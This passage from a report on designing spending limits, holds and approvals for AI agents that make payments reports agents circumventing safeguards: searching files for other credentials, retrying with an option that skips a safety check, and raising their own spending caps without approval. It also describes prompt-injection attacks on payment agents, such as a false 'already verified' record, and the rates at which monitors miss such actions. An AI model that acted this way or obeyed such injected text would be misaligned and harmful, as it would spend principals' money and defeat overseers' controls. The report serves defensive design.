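But Singapore's automatic release is a risky default for agents. A bank customer usually knows that she has just made a payment, and the notice appears where she made it, so if she does nothing, she probably wants the payment to go through. When an agent makes the payment, the principal may not respond only because she is asleep. A 24-hour hold that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends 39 hours before a manager returns to her desk at 9 a.m. on Monday, and if nobody checks the payment during the hold, the hold only delays the loss.

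The hold should therefore last longer than the principal's longest absence, or the payment should be cancelled when the hold ends. The better choice depends on the payment. If a regular supplier's invoice matches an order, the payment could go out automatically when the hold ends, since it is unlikely to be wrong and paying late may bring a fee. A first payment to a stranger's bank account should be cancelled unless the manager approves it.

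Held payments also need their own cap. Without one, a faulty agent could queue twenty $400 payments over a weekend, each too large to go through immediately, and $8,000 would go out as the holds expired.

An invoice due in ten days can safely wait until tomorrow, but a cheap flight may sell out and an auction will end. For actions that can't wait, the firm has to decide in advance whether the agent may go ahead, within a small allowance, or must miss the opportunity.

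Holds also work for actions that don't involve money. An email can sit in the outbox for half an hour before it goes to 400 clients, and a bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days is in effect a hold on deletion. Holding a reply in a live chat is more difficult, because even a five-minute delay may make the reply useless.

### What to tell an agent after a refusal

When a card payment fails, a shopper will usually call the bank or use another card, but an agent may retry the same payment every second or try something more harmful.

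Anthropic describes several such cases, adapted from its internal log of incidents. After a login error, one agent searched configuration files for other credentials that might work. When a safety check stopped a software release, another agent retried with an option that skipped the check. A shopping agent whose card is declined might similarly look for another card in its principal's files.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to check the agent's riskier actions before they happen. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask a person. If no person is available, the program shuts down.

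Giving the agent a reason makes false positives much cheaper. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If every wrong block ended the job, and the errors were independent, a job with 200 actions would have a 55% chance of stopping for no good reason:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

When the check wrongly blocks an action, the agent can try another way, and it usually needs only one retry. But the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, so it can't replace a hard cap.

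Sasidharan and colleagues describe PayPal's gateway. When it refuses a request because of a spending limit, it gives the reason and a hint about when to try again. Every response also shows how much of the limit has been used, what the limit covers, when it resets and whether a pause is in force. Programming agents can display this as a live status line.

With a rolling window, the system has to work out the time to try again. Suppose an agent has a cap of $200 in any 24 hours, and it has spent $150 at 10:00 and $40 at 15:00. At 16:00 it asks to pay $80, which would make $270. The payment will fit at 10:00 the next day, when the $150 drops out of the window. A useful refusal would be:

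"Your $80 payment to Northside Paper was refused because you have already spent $190 of your $200 limit for office supplies. You may try again tomorrow at 10:00. Do not retry before then, split the order, or use another card."

The last sentence is only a request, and a faulty agent may ignore it. The system should reject early retries without passing them on, and alert the principal after three.

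Full explanations suit budgets better than fraud rules, because fraudsters probe for thresholds. PayPal's gateway discloses budget information, but it gives the same reply whether a requested AI model is forbidden or doesn't exist, and records the real reason where only its operators can see it. A fraud rule for an agent could likewise withhold its exact threshold, as long as the agent still learns that it must stop and wait for its principal.

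### Approval requests that nobody reads

For an agent, step-up authentication usually means asking the principal to approve the action. This is the natural response to an unusual payment, but it becomes less effective each time the principal has to approve something harmless.

The best recent data come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and an earlier post from the company gave 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

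In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

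The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than with their own files or money. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most of these requests with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent study would help. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% would be expected if people stop reading the requests, and managers who approve payments between meetings may not do much better.

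Some users stop the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful commands. Besides taking a few seconds to approve, a false positive therefore makes the principal less likely to catch the next bad payment or to leave the check on.

People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Part of the gap may exist because a plan contains more to disagree with. But the gap still suggests that a principal should approve a few larger decisions instead of many small ones.

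If the office agent that may pay 15 invoices a day asked about each one, the manager would get about 300 requests in a month of 20 working days. It could instead send her one list each afternoon, with new suppliers and unusual amounts at the top, and hold the payments until she approved it. Separate requests would then be rare enough to stand out. Each should show the payee, the amount and the day's total so far, because "Approve payment?" gives her nothing to check. She should also have to answer each request somewhere the agent can't reach, so that it can't approve its own payment.

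Approval shouldn't be the only protection against a large loss. If the manager caught bad payments at the testers' average rate, she would stop one or two out of ten. The cap on total spending has to limit the damage from the others.

### Combining the responses

A firm can choose different responses for different limits. The spending rules in PayPal's gateway show how to combine them so that small problems bring a mild response and larger ones a firm stop.

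In a typical rule, a developer gets a warning email at 90% of the monthly allowance. At 100%, the gateway blocks further requests and sends a second email. The block lifts automatically when the new month begins. It covers only the models the limit applies to, so a developer who has used up the budget for the most expensive models can continue with cheaper ones. The system sends one email each time someone crosses a threshold, not one for every request, which should help keep the warnings readable. Managers can get a summary at the end of the period.

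The gateway can also pause someone for a fixed number of hours, with a message saying when the pause ends. It imposes each pause at most once per window, so a developer who comes back hours later doesn't run into the same pause again.

Suppose a firm copies these rules for an agent. The agent may spend $2,000 a month, with a warning at $1,800, and the system pauses it for four hours when it reaches $150 in a day. At midnight on the first of the month, a fault makes it spend $60 an hour:

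| Time | Event | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 02:30 | First pause, with an email to the manager | $150 |
| Day 1, 06:30 | Pause ends | $150 |
| Day 2, 00:00 | Daily count restarts | $1,200 |
| Day 2, 02:30 | Second pause | $1,350 |
| Day 2, 06:30 | Pause ends | $1,350 |
| Day 2, 14:00 | Warning at 90% | $1,800 |
| Day 2, 17:20 | Block at 100% | $2,000 |

A pause that lifts automatically helps only if someone acts during it. If the manager reads the first email before 06:30 and switches the agent off, the firm loses $150. If she ignores every message, it loses the full $2,000, eight hours later than it would have without the two pauses.

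The 90% warning may also come too late. For a cap of B dollars, a warning at w dollars and a spending rate of r dollars an hour, the notice in hours is

(B − w) / r

A warning that comes $200 before the cap gives the manager three hours and 20 minutes' notice of a fault that costs $60 an hour. The same warning would give her 20 hours if a developer were spending $10 an hour, but only 200 seconds if an agent were spending a dollar a second. It's better to decide how much notice she needs and set the warning to match. For eight hours' notice of the $60-an-hour fault, the warning has to come $480 before the cap, at 76% of the $2,000 limit.

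Pausing only once per window also makes more sense for people than for agents. A second pause in one day would irritate a developer who had already waited out the first. If the firm paused its agent after every further $150, the faulty agent would spend $600 on the first day instead of $1,200, and the manager would have four emails about it by the next morning. On a legitimately busy day, however, the agent would be delayed four hours for each extra $150.

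## Letting urgent legitimate work through

A four-hour pause does little harm when an agent is ordering printer paper, but it could strand a traveller whose agent is rebooking a cancelled flight. Some payments have to go out at once even though they break the limit. But scammers also tell people that a payment can't wait. When the UK government proposed giving banks more time to investigate suspicious transfers, the minister responsible said the time would help "break the fraudster's spell", according to the law firm EMM Legal.

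A claim of urgency is weak evidence. Suppose an agent receives ten notices of cancelled flights, of which eight are real and two are fake. All ten are marked urgent, so the urgency doesn't help the agent tell them apart, and the chance that any one notice is fake is still 20%. Checking with the airline helps far more. If the airline's system confirms 95% of real cancellations and only 1% of fake ones, the chance that a confirmed notice is fake falls to about 0.3%.

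### Clearing payees and bills in advance

Many urgent payments are predictable. Singapore's banks exempt standing instructions and bill payments from their 24-hour holds for this reason, and Brazil lets customers approve payees in advance.

Brazil's rule is aimed at robbers and kidnappers who force victims to send them money through Pix, the country's instant payment system. Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 142* (2021) requires banks to cap an account's transfers to other private individuals at a total of R$1,000 between 20:00 and 06:00. Customers can register accounts that may receive more, but an online registration takes at least 24 hours to work, so a robber who forces a victim to register his account at 21:00 can't use it to get more money that night.

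To get around a nighttime limit, a criminal might force a customer to schedule a large transfer for the next day. Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB nº 331* (2022) closed that gap by applying the R$1,000 limit to next-day transfers that a customer schedules between 20:00 and midnight. Similarly, if an agent prepares a payment at night to go out at dawn, the payment should count toward the night's cap.

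Brazil's night limit doesn't cover payments to companies, so a customer could still buy a R$3,000 air ticket at two in the morning if her other limits allowed it. This exemption avoids blocking many legitimate payments, but it also lets a fraudster with a company account receive payments above the night limit.

An exemption for an agent should specify the payee, the amount and how often the agent may use it. An office agent might be allowed to pay the electricity company up to $150 once a month outside its daily cap. Without the once-a-month limit, it could pay the same bill five times. If the company's account number changes, the exemption should stop until the principal renews it.

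Principals can also give notice of a busy period. Someone who travels from Monday to Thursday could raise her agent's daily cap from $300 to $1,000 for those days, for airlines and hotels only. The increase should end automatically on Thursday night. It also needs a limit on total spending for the trip, because four days at $1,000 would expose her to a loss of $4,000. A limit of $1,500 would still pay for one expensive change of plan.

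### Limits that fall at once and rise slowly

Temporary increases are dangerous if a thief can get one too. Under Brazil's 2022 instruction, banks had to lower an individual's Pix limit immediately on request. They could refuse to raise it, and had to wait 24 to 48 hours before applying any increase they approved. The 24-hour minimum delay for online requests is still in force. Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB 746* (2026), which takes effect on 1 October 2026, also lets banks decide whether to grant increases. Customers can set their limit to zero, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025).

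The difference makes sense because a mistaken cut usually does less harm than a mistaken increase. But a customer who cuts her limit on Saturday and finds a flat on Sunday may have to wait until Monday or Tuesday to send the deposit.

The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation lets customers ask their bank to cap their instant transfers, per day or per transaction, and change the cap at any time before they place an order. If an order would exceed the cap, the bank must refuse it and tell the customer how to change the cap.

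Letting customers raise their own cap is excellent for someone with a real emergency, who can raise it and pay within a minute or so. But a scammer on the phone with a customer can tell her to do the same, and the bank's message will include the instructions. An agent with full access to her account could raise its own cap.

The EU's rules may become more like Brazil's. According to Binar, a technology vendor, the EU's coming Payment Services Regulation includes a waiting period for changes to spending limits, modelled on the four hours that Dutch banks use. Another vendor, Finologee, expects most of the regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would mean 2028. Neither summary is a substitute for the final legal text.

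Brazil's approach suits agents better. An agent could lower its own cap at any time, but only the principal could raise it, and the increase would take effect a day later. The delay gives her time to reconsider, which is useful because she, like Claude Code's users, may approve some requests without reading them closely.

### Delays that end when somebody checks

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets UK banks delay a payment for longer, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. A bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It can then delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, while it contacts the payer or others who can help. An order placed on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday.

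In its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the FCA warns banks not to treat an unusual payment as automatically suspicious, because even people with very regular habits sometimes make one. A bank must also release a delayed payment as soon as it establishes that the payment should go through, even if the four days have not ended. The FCA expects that banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time. An agent's principal also needs to be able to reach someone in real time, including outside office hours.

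The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and must cover any resulting late fees or interest. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. So a traveller who lost a cheap fare to a delay would probably have to pay the difference herself. The power to delay payments doesn't apply to card payments that a merchant initiates, and larger companies can agree with their bank to be exempt.

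India's central bank has proposed a shorter delay that would apply even without suspicion of fraud. It published a discussion paper on safeguards against payment fraud on 9 April 2026 (RBI, 2026). Reuters' *India mulls payment lags, checks for senior citizens as digital fraud rises* (2026) describes a one-hour delay on transfers of more than 10,000 rupees (about $108) between accounts. The customer could cancel during that hour. Merchant payments would be exempt, according to Electronic Payments International, and customers could whitelist genuine transactions, according to Vision IAS's *RBI proposes new safeguards to curb rising digital payment frauds* (2026).

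*RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay on Large Digital Payments to Combat Fraud* quotes the RBI's reasoning that a delay "breaks the fraudster's psychological control". That works for a person, who can use the hour to calm down or call a friend. An agent won't calm down, so the hour helps only if somebody else looks at the payment.

#### What the figures show

Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* reports 2.8 million digital fraud cases in India in 2025, with losses of 229 billion rupees. The average loss was about 82,000 rupees a case, far above the proposed 10,000-rupee threshold. But unless the rule adds transfers together, a scammer could avoid the delay by asking for nine transfers of just over 9,000 rupees each.

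These figures describe the fraud problem but can't show whether a delay would reduce it. The UK and Brazilian documents don't give figures for losses avoided or complaints either. The FCA expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually sent it. In 2024 it planned to collect this data through its ordinary supervision. Brazil requires banks to record fraud daily and report on it monthly to their own managers and auditors, but not to publish the reports. A good measure would be the number of genuine payments delayed for each fraud stopped, and a firm could easily track the equivalent for its own agents.

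### Who may declare an emergency

An agent should be able to request an emergency payment but not approve one. It learns about most emergencies from messages that anyone can send, and if it believes a false message, it will report the emergency in good faith. An agent may also start calling ordinary payments urgent if that gets them past the cap. Anthropic's incident log includes cases of agents looking for a way around a block.

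Urgent work should go through only if the principal or a second approver she has named approves it, or if it passes a check she set up beforehand. The check has to use information that the sender of the urgent message doesn't control. If the message says a flight was cancelled, for example, the agent could look up the flight number from the original booking in the airline's own system, without following any link in the message.

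The RBI's paper offers a precedent for the second approver. Under one proposal, people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities would choose a trusted person to authenticate large payments, according to Indian Grapevine's *RBI proposes lagged credit for push payments, kill switch*. Outlook Business gives the threshold as 50,000 rupees. A firm could name a colleague in another time zone who could approve up to $1,000. The colleague should call the airline on a number she finds herself. A second AI agent that reads the same email would be a poor approver, because the false message could deceive both agents.

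The principal could also let the agent call and wake her. A $900 decision may well be worth a phone call, but if the agent calls every time a fare goes up, she will soon turn her phone off.

Anyone on the list should be able to stop payments without waiting for the others. The RBI also proposed a "kill switch" that would let customers turn off all their digital payments at once. An agent's principal and second approver should each have one, but only the principal should be able to turn payments back on.

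### A reserve for emergencies

If nobody is awake to approve spending, the agent needs some money it can use without waiting. Permanently raising its daily cap would provide this, but would also increase how much a faulty agent could spend. If nobody noticed the fault for two weeks, the agent could spend $4,200 with a cap of $300 a day, or $16,800 with a cap of $1,200.

A separate reserve of $900 would increase the possible loss to only $5,100. The agent can use the reserve once, and it doesn't refill at midnight. The principal refills it after looking at what the agent bought.

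She should also decide in advance which jobs can use it. It best suits jobs where a delay would do more harm than a mistake, such as paying the $50 bill that keeps a firm's website online. For small jobs like this, the firm could also reserve $50 of the ordinary daily cap. Otherwise, the agent might spend the rest of the cap on printer paper an hour before the bill arrives.

The same test works for actions that don't spend money. Suppose an agent finds at night that a link to a client's files is open to the public. It should be able to turn the link off even if it has used up its daily allowance of changes, because the files stay exposed until it does, and anyone can turn the link back on in the morning. Deleting the files would be harder to undo, so that should wait for a person.

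### The cancelled flight

A consultant is due to fly at 10:00 to run a workshop that pays $2,700. At 02:00, while she is asleep with her phone off, her agent receives an email saying that the airline has cancelled the flight. The airline's free replacement would arrive too late. The agent finds one seat on another flight for $900, but its spending cap is $300 a day. Another traveller will buy the seat at 05:00, before the consultant wakes at 06:30.

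Now suppose that the email is fake and her flight is still running. The email links to an imitation booking site that will take $900 and provide no ticket. The results depend on how she has set up the agent:

| Design | If the cancellation is real | If the notice is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $300 | She misses the workshop | She loses nothing |
| Agent can raise its own cap | Agent books at 02:01 | She loses $900, and perhaps more |
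| Increase takes 24 hours | She misses the workshop | She loses nothing if she cancels the increase |
| One-hour hold, then automatic payment | Agent books at 03:00 | She loses $900 because she is asleep |
| Hold until she approves | The seat has gone by 06:30 | She loses nothing if she checks |
| Travel window of $1,000 a day | Agent books at 02:01 | She loses $900 if the site passes as a travel firm |
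| $900 reserve on the agent's word | Agent books at 02:01 | She loses $900, but only once |
| $900 reserve for registered airlines only | Agent books at 02:01 if the airline is registered | She loses nothing |
| Second approver who calls the airline | Agent books at about 02:20 if the approver answers | She loses nothing |
| $900 reserve after a check of the flight's status | Agent books at 02:01 if the airline's system confirms | She loses nothing |

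There is a reasonable argument for accepting the agent's word here. The workshop pays $2,700 and the new ticket costs $900, so wrongly refusing a real emergency costs her $1,800. If one notice in five is fake, the average costs for each notice are:

- **Always refuse:** 0.8 × $1,800 = $1,440
- **Always pay:** 0.2 × $900 = $180

Under the cost rule for stopping payments, she should refuse only if more than two-thirds of the notices are fake. But the share of fakes could rise quickly once thieves learn that a cancellation notice releases $900. Allowing only one use of the reserve limits the losses while she finds out how many notices are fake.

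The status check does better still. Using the earlier figures, it would miss 5% of real cancellations and wrongly confirm 1% of fake ones:

(0.8 × 0.05 × $1,800) + (0.2 × 0.01 × $900) ≈ $74

Nearly all of the $74 comes from real cancellations that the airline's system doesn't show. The agent should send those to the second approver, which would reduce the cost further.

Registering airlines in advance stops the imitation site, but it doesn't stop every false alarm. If the agent misreads an email about somebody else's flight, it may buy a genuine $900 ticket from a registered airline. The status check would catch this mistake, because her own flight still appears as running. She should therefore require both. The night would then go like this:

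1. At 02:00 the agent requests $900 from the reserve and gives the flight number and the new airline.
2. Separate software finds her flight number in the original booking and looks it up in the airline's system.
3. The software confirms that the new airline is registered, that the price is no more than $900 and that the reserve is unused.
4. If everything passes, the payment goes out at 02:01. The software marks the reserve as used and messages the consultant and the second approver.
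5. If the lookup fails, the software calls the second approver. Without an answer, it refuses the payment.

If the new airline also cancels at 04:00, the reserve will be empty. The agent will need the second approver, even if the notice is real.

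## Putting the limit where the agent cannot change it

In the cancelled-flight example, separate software controlled whether the $900 could leave the reserve. If the consultant had instead told the agent to keep track of the reserve itself and use it only once, an agent that believed a false cancellation notice might also have believed a second message saying that she had refilled the reserve. The limit should work even when the agent is wrong, because that is when people need it most.

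### Four places to enforce a limit

A principal can put a limit in the agent's instructions, in the software that runs the agent, in the wallet or payment service, or with the card's issuer. The agent has less influence over a limit that is further from it, but less information about the purchase is available there.

Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $50 a day on office supplies. An email that seems to come from the manager asks it to buy a $50 gift card for a client, and the stationery shop the agent usually uses also sells gift cards.

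| Where the limit is | Information available | Information missing | If the email deceives the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The manager's original request, the email and the basket | Other agents' spending, and often the agent's own earlier spending | The limit may fail as well, and the agent may buy several gift cards |
| Software that runs the agent | Each request to a tool, with the basket if the tool lists it | The real purpose, and purchases made some other way | A rule against gift cards blocks the order |
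| Wallet or payment service | The amount, the payee and the wallet's earlier payments | The email, and usually the basket | One gift card goes through, but the cap blocks a second |
| Issuer | The amount, the type of shop and every payment on the card | The email and the basket | One gift card goes through, but the cap blocks a second |

An issuer can enforce a limit of $50 a day but can't tell office supplies from gift cards, because the merchant category code identifies the type of shop, not what was bought. The agent has the best chance of noticing that the request is odd. Its instructions are also a good place for preferences that would be tedious to write as strict rules, such as buying recycled paper when the price is similar. But the same model reads the false email and applies the instructions, so an email that deceives it may also lead it to misapply them.

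The software that runs the agent passes the model's requests to tools that buy things, send messages or change files. It is the only one of the four places that can cap the office agent's emails and deletions, since those never reach a bank. But if the agent shops by clicking through a website, the software may not have a clear list of what is in the basket. The software also often runs on the same computer as the agent, and an agent that can edit files there may be able to edit its own limit. The firm should keep the rules and the running totals on a system where the agent has no write permission.

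A wallet's cap doesn't count purchases on a card that a shop has saved. The card issuer's cap counts purchases on that card wherever the agent uses it, but not payments from the wallet. A firm that gives an agent both a wallet and a card therefore has to split the daily budget between the two caps.

Honest mistakes can be harder to catch than the gift card purchase. If the agent orders $40 of ink for the wrong printer, the amount, the shop and the type of shop are all within the limits. Only a rule that names the right ink would block the order, and few firms will write one for every item they buy. The cap still limits the mistake to one day's budget.

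### Testing a check outside the model

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compares AI models that have only their instructions with the same models behind a separate check. The attacks came from a public contest between March and August 2026, in which people tried to talk a payment agent into sending money where its policy didn't allow. The contest used a simulated bank and paid $6,500 in real prizes.

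Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks against 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one arrangement, the simulated bank carried out any valid transfer the model requested. In the other, ordinary software with no AI model first checked each transfer against a written policy and refused any that broke it. The model, the attack and the settings were the same in both arrangements.

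The contest had five policy levels:

| Level | Whom the agent may pay | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 maximum |
| 2 | Three approved recipients | $2,500 maximum |
| 3 | One approved recipient | $500 maximum, with caps per payment and per day |
| 4 | One approved recipient | $1,000 maximum, with caps and a required audit code |
| 5 | Nobody | No power to pay |

At Level 1 no recipient is forbidden, so the comparison starts at Level 2. The results count the runs in which at least one forbidden transfer went through:

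| Levels | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 140 of 76,842 (0.18%) | 0 of 69,297 |
| 5 | 5,362 of 22,320 (24%) | 0 of 20,109 |

The check allowed payments to approved recipients in 25,370 of the runs at Levels 2 to 4, so its zero at those levels did not come from blocking everything. Uchibeke earlier measured the check as typically taking 53 milliseconds, which is trivial for an agent that needs at least several seconds to respond.

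Level 5's instructions told the model to try the transfer and promised that a guard would intercept it, so the 24% result is weak evidence of how easy the models are to trick. It does show a danger in telling an agent that something else will catch its mistakes, because the payments go through if that safeguard is missing. The zero result with the check was expected, because the policy allowed no payments.

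One trick accounted for most of the failures at Levels 2 to 4. In 112 of the 140 runs, the attacker's messages included a false record that someone had already verified the recipient. Seven of the models accepted it at least once. The false record had no effect on the separate check, which compared the actual recipient with the approved list and did not use the conversation.

#### Could a firm just choose a careful model?

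Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers at Levels 2 to 4, even without the check. A firm might reasonably conclude that it could use one of those models and skip the extra software.

Uchibeke argues against relying on this, partly because attacks that worked on one model mostly failed on the others. When Uchibeke replayed the attackers' full conversations, 73 attacks succeeded against at least one model. Of those, 33 worked on only one, and none worked on more than five. Switching models would probably defeat a known attack, but the firm wouldn't know which attacks might work on the new model. A model's maker can also update the model, whereas a list of approved recipients stays the same until somebody edits it.

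Only 24 of the 790 contest sessions at these levels produced any of the 140 forbidden transfers, and one session produced 67 of them, so the 0.18% is a poor estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed. The check let no forbidden transfers through in those 790 sessions, but it could still fail. The earlier 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% of sessions.

#### What the test leaves open

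A bigger problem for someone setting a velocity limit is that the test was mostly about recipients. The check refused 187 transfers at Levels 2 to 4, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't approved and only 13 because they broke a limit. These refusals are strong evidence for enforcing an approved list outside the model. The same reasoning applies to a spending cap, but the test did much less to challenge one.

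The check also could not judge whether an allowed payment was a good idea. At Level 4, 79% of the runs without the check led to a payment request, nearly always to the approved recipient. The instructions allowed payments with the right paperwork, so some of these requests may have been proper responses to what the attacker wrote. Nobody assessed which ones a real principal would have wanted. Because every message came from an attacker, the results can't show how many legitimate payments the check would delay.

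Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, so an independent replication would be valuable. Most of the data and the analysis code are public, which should make replication easier.

### How current products set limits

Several companies now sell or publish ways to keep an agent's limit outside the model. These methods differ in whether they cap a single payment or a running total, and in who sets the cap.

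#### Google's AP2 mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. It is the most detailed of these systems because it divides the checking of a purchase among the parties that have the information to do it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate sets which items the agent may buy and how many, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the firm that supplies the payment credential.

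The merchant would reject an order for four printers if the checkout mandate covered only one. A mandate that lists only paper wouldn't cover the gift card. But a counterfeit shop has no reason to enforce a rule that would lose it a sale, so the payment mandate should also name the permitted payees.

When the principal won't be present for the purchase, she approves these conditions in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires her to do this on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without an AI model. The company that makes the agent may also provide this screen, and in one version of the system its key signs the mandate instead of hers. She then has to trust that company to keep the agent separate from the screen.

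AP2's sample mandate allows up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour. The agent uses it to buy a $199 pair of trainers. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the job. This is good advice, particularly because AP2's specification for payment mandates gives no procedure for revoking one early.

For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* combines three settings: how often the agent may use the mandate, how many times, and how much it may spend in total. The total budget never resets. If the frequency is "on demand" and the budget is $1,000, the agent could spend it all within a minute. Changing the frequency to daily and adding a maximum of $100 for each payment would limit the agent to $100 a day, but it then couldn't make two $20 purchases on the same day.

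Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to present a mandate for a second purchase unless the first is rejected. A faulty agent might do it anyway, so whoever checks the budget should reserve the amount of each purchase before approving it, as Wang's software does.

AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for each payment in cents, but the example next to that definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its example budget is 1000.00, with no unit given. If one company writes a budget in cents and another reads it in dollars, a $1,000 limit becomes $100,000.

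Visa's and Mastercard's agentic tokens can fit into the same process, because the firm that supplies the payment credential may ask the card network for a token made for agent purchases. The principal should ask her issuer whether the token has a cumulative cap as well as a per-purchase limit, when it expires, and how to cancel it.

#### Stripe's shared payment tokens

Stripe's token mainly protects the buyer from the seller. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, a private preview as of June 2026, the agent creates a token for one seller and sets its maximum to the purchase total. The seller never receives the card number and can't charge more than the maximum. According to Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, every token must have a maximum, while an expiry time is optional. The agent can also revoke the token at any time.

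A payment token with a $50 limit would stop a shop from charging $500 for a $50 order. It wouldn't stop an agent from spending $500, because the agent's side sets the limit. The agent could also create ten tokens of $50 each. The business that runs the agent therefore needs its own cap on total spending, in code that the model can't change.

An early version of Stripe's code library also lists an interval after which a token's limit resets. A resetting limit could suit a monthly bill, but it would still cover only one token.

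#### Wallets from Circle and Coinbase

Circle issues USDC, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar, and offers wallets for agents that spend it. Of the products here, its limits are the closest to a bank's velocity limits. As of December 2026, the owner can set custom caps per transaction, day, week and month, but must set all four. Without custom caps, the limit is 100 USDC a month. The time-based caps use rolling windows, according to Circle's command reference. Spending on one supported blockchain also reduces the allowance on the others, according to the trade site Stablecoin Insider, so an agent can't spend more by switching blockchains.

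The owner has to reset an existing limit before setting a new one. In between, the wallet goes back to the default unless another limit applies. An agent with a cap of 10 USDC a day could then spend up to 100 USDC at once, so the owner should pause the agent before changing the limit.

Some purchases on a blockchain also take two steps. The agent first approves another program to withdraw money, and the program withdraws it later. Circle counts the full amount at the approval, but lowering the cap afterwards doesn't cancel the approval, so the program can still withdraw the money outside Circle's checks. skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a set of instructions for agents that use Circle's wallets, warns against claiming that the cap covers these approvals until someone has confirmed that this feature is active.

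According to Stablecoin Insider, the owner can stop an agent completely by logging it out, though this won't bring back money that has already moved.

Coinbase lets the owner set a spending limit for each call and each session in the wallet's interface. The agent can't change either limit, add funds or send money to an arbitrary address. It can only pay for services that use x402. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* adds that the private keys stay on Coinbase's systems and never reach the AI model. If the agent had its own copy of the keys, it could sign payments without going through the limits.

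#### Amazon's payment sessions

In AgentCore payments, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched as a preview, a developer opens a session with a time limit and, optionally, a budget. One example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes. Once the agent reaches either limit, the service denies further payments in that session. According to TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase*, AWS says it enforces the limits in its own infrastructure.

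The session total is the only limit in AWS's *SessionLimits*, so the agent could spend all $100 on its first purchase. The total also starts again with each new session. If the firm's software opened a new $100 session every hour, the agent could spend $2,400 a day:

$100 × 24 = $2,400

AWS also offers a tool that lets an AI coding agent set up the whole system, including the sessions. The agent that spends the money shouldn't have the coding agent's permissions, because anyone who can open a session can choose its budget.

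#### The products compared

| Product | Cap per payment | Cumulative cap | Expiry | Early revocation | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's shared payment tokens | Yes, through the token's maximum | For one token only | Optional | Yes, by the agent | June 2026, private preview |
| AP2's payment mandates | Yes | Over the life of the mandate | Optional | – | Version 0.2 |
| Circle's agent wallets | Yes | Daily, weekly and monthly | – | Owner can log the agent out | December 2026 |
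| Coinbase's agent wallets | Yes | For each session | – | – | Undated |
| AWS's payment sessions | – | For each session | Yes | – | Undated, launched as a preview |

A dash means the documents named here don't describe the feature, though the product may still have it. A principal who needs the feature should ask the provider about it before handing over any money.

Of the five, only Circle's wallets combine a cap per payment with rolling caps on the total. An AP2 mandate is better if the principal cares about which items the agent buys. A firm could use an AP2 mandate to restrict the items and a card with its own daily limit to cap the total, so that a mistake in one leaves the other in place.

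### Who can raise the limit

A limit outside the model is still weak if the agent can approve its own request for a higher one. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found in *I-HITL* (October 2026) that nine of ten AI models raised their own spending cap without human approval in at least one run.

Raising a limit should require approval through a channel that the agent doesn't control. The agent must not be able to read the approval request, answer it or change where it goes. This rules out a confirmation box on the agent's own screen, and any account or device that the agent can use on its principal's behalf. Instructing the agent to leave the approval to its principal isn't enough, because the limit would then depend on the agent following instructions.

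Breckenridge and colleagues also prove, within a formal model, that a separate trusted device is necessary. If every message to the payment service passes through a computer that the agent controls, the service can't tell the principal's approval from the agent's. The device must also be able to prove to the service that the approval came from it. Their prototype uses an ordinary phone, on which the principal presses a button or gives a fingerprint or similar evidence. The proof assumes that the agent can't physically touch the phone and that the service is honest. It doesn't cover a principal who approves a request without reading it.

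The rule needs to cover every change that has the same effect as a higher cap. For the office agent, these would include:

- opening a new card, wallet or session with its own allowance
- resetting the running total or extending an expiry date
- adding a payee or a permitted type of shop
- adding money to a prepaid wallet
- switching off the check, even briefly for maintenance.

Lowering a cap or stopping payments doesn't need this protection, but undoing either does, with the usual one-day delay.

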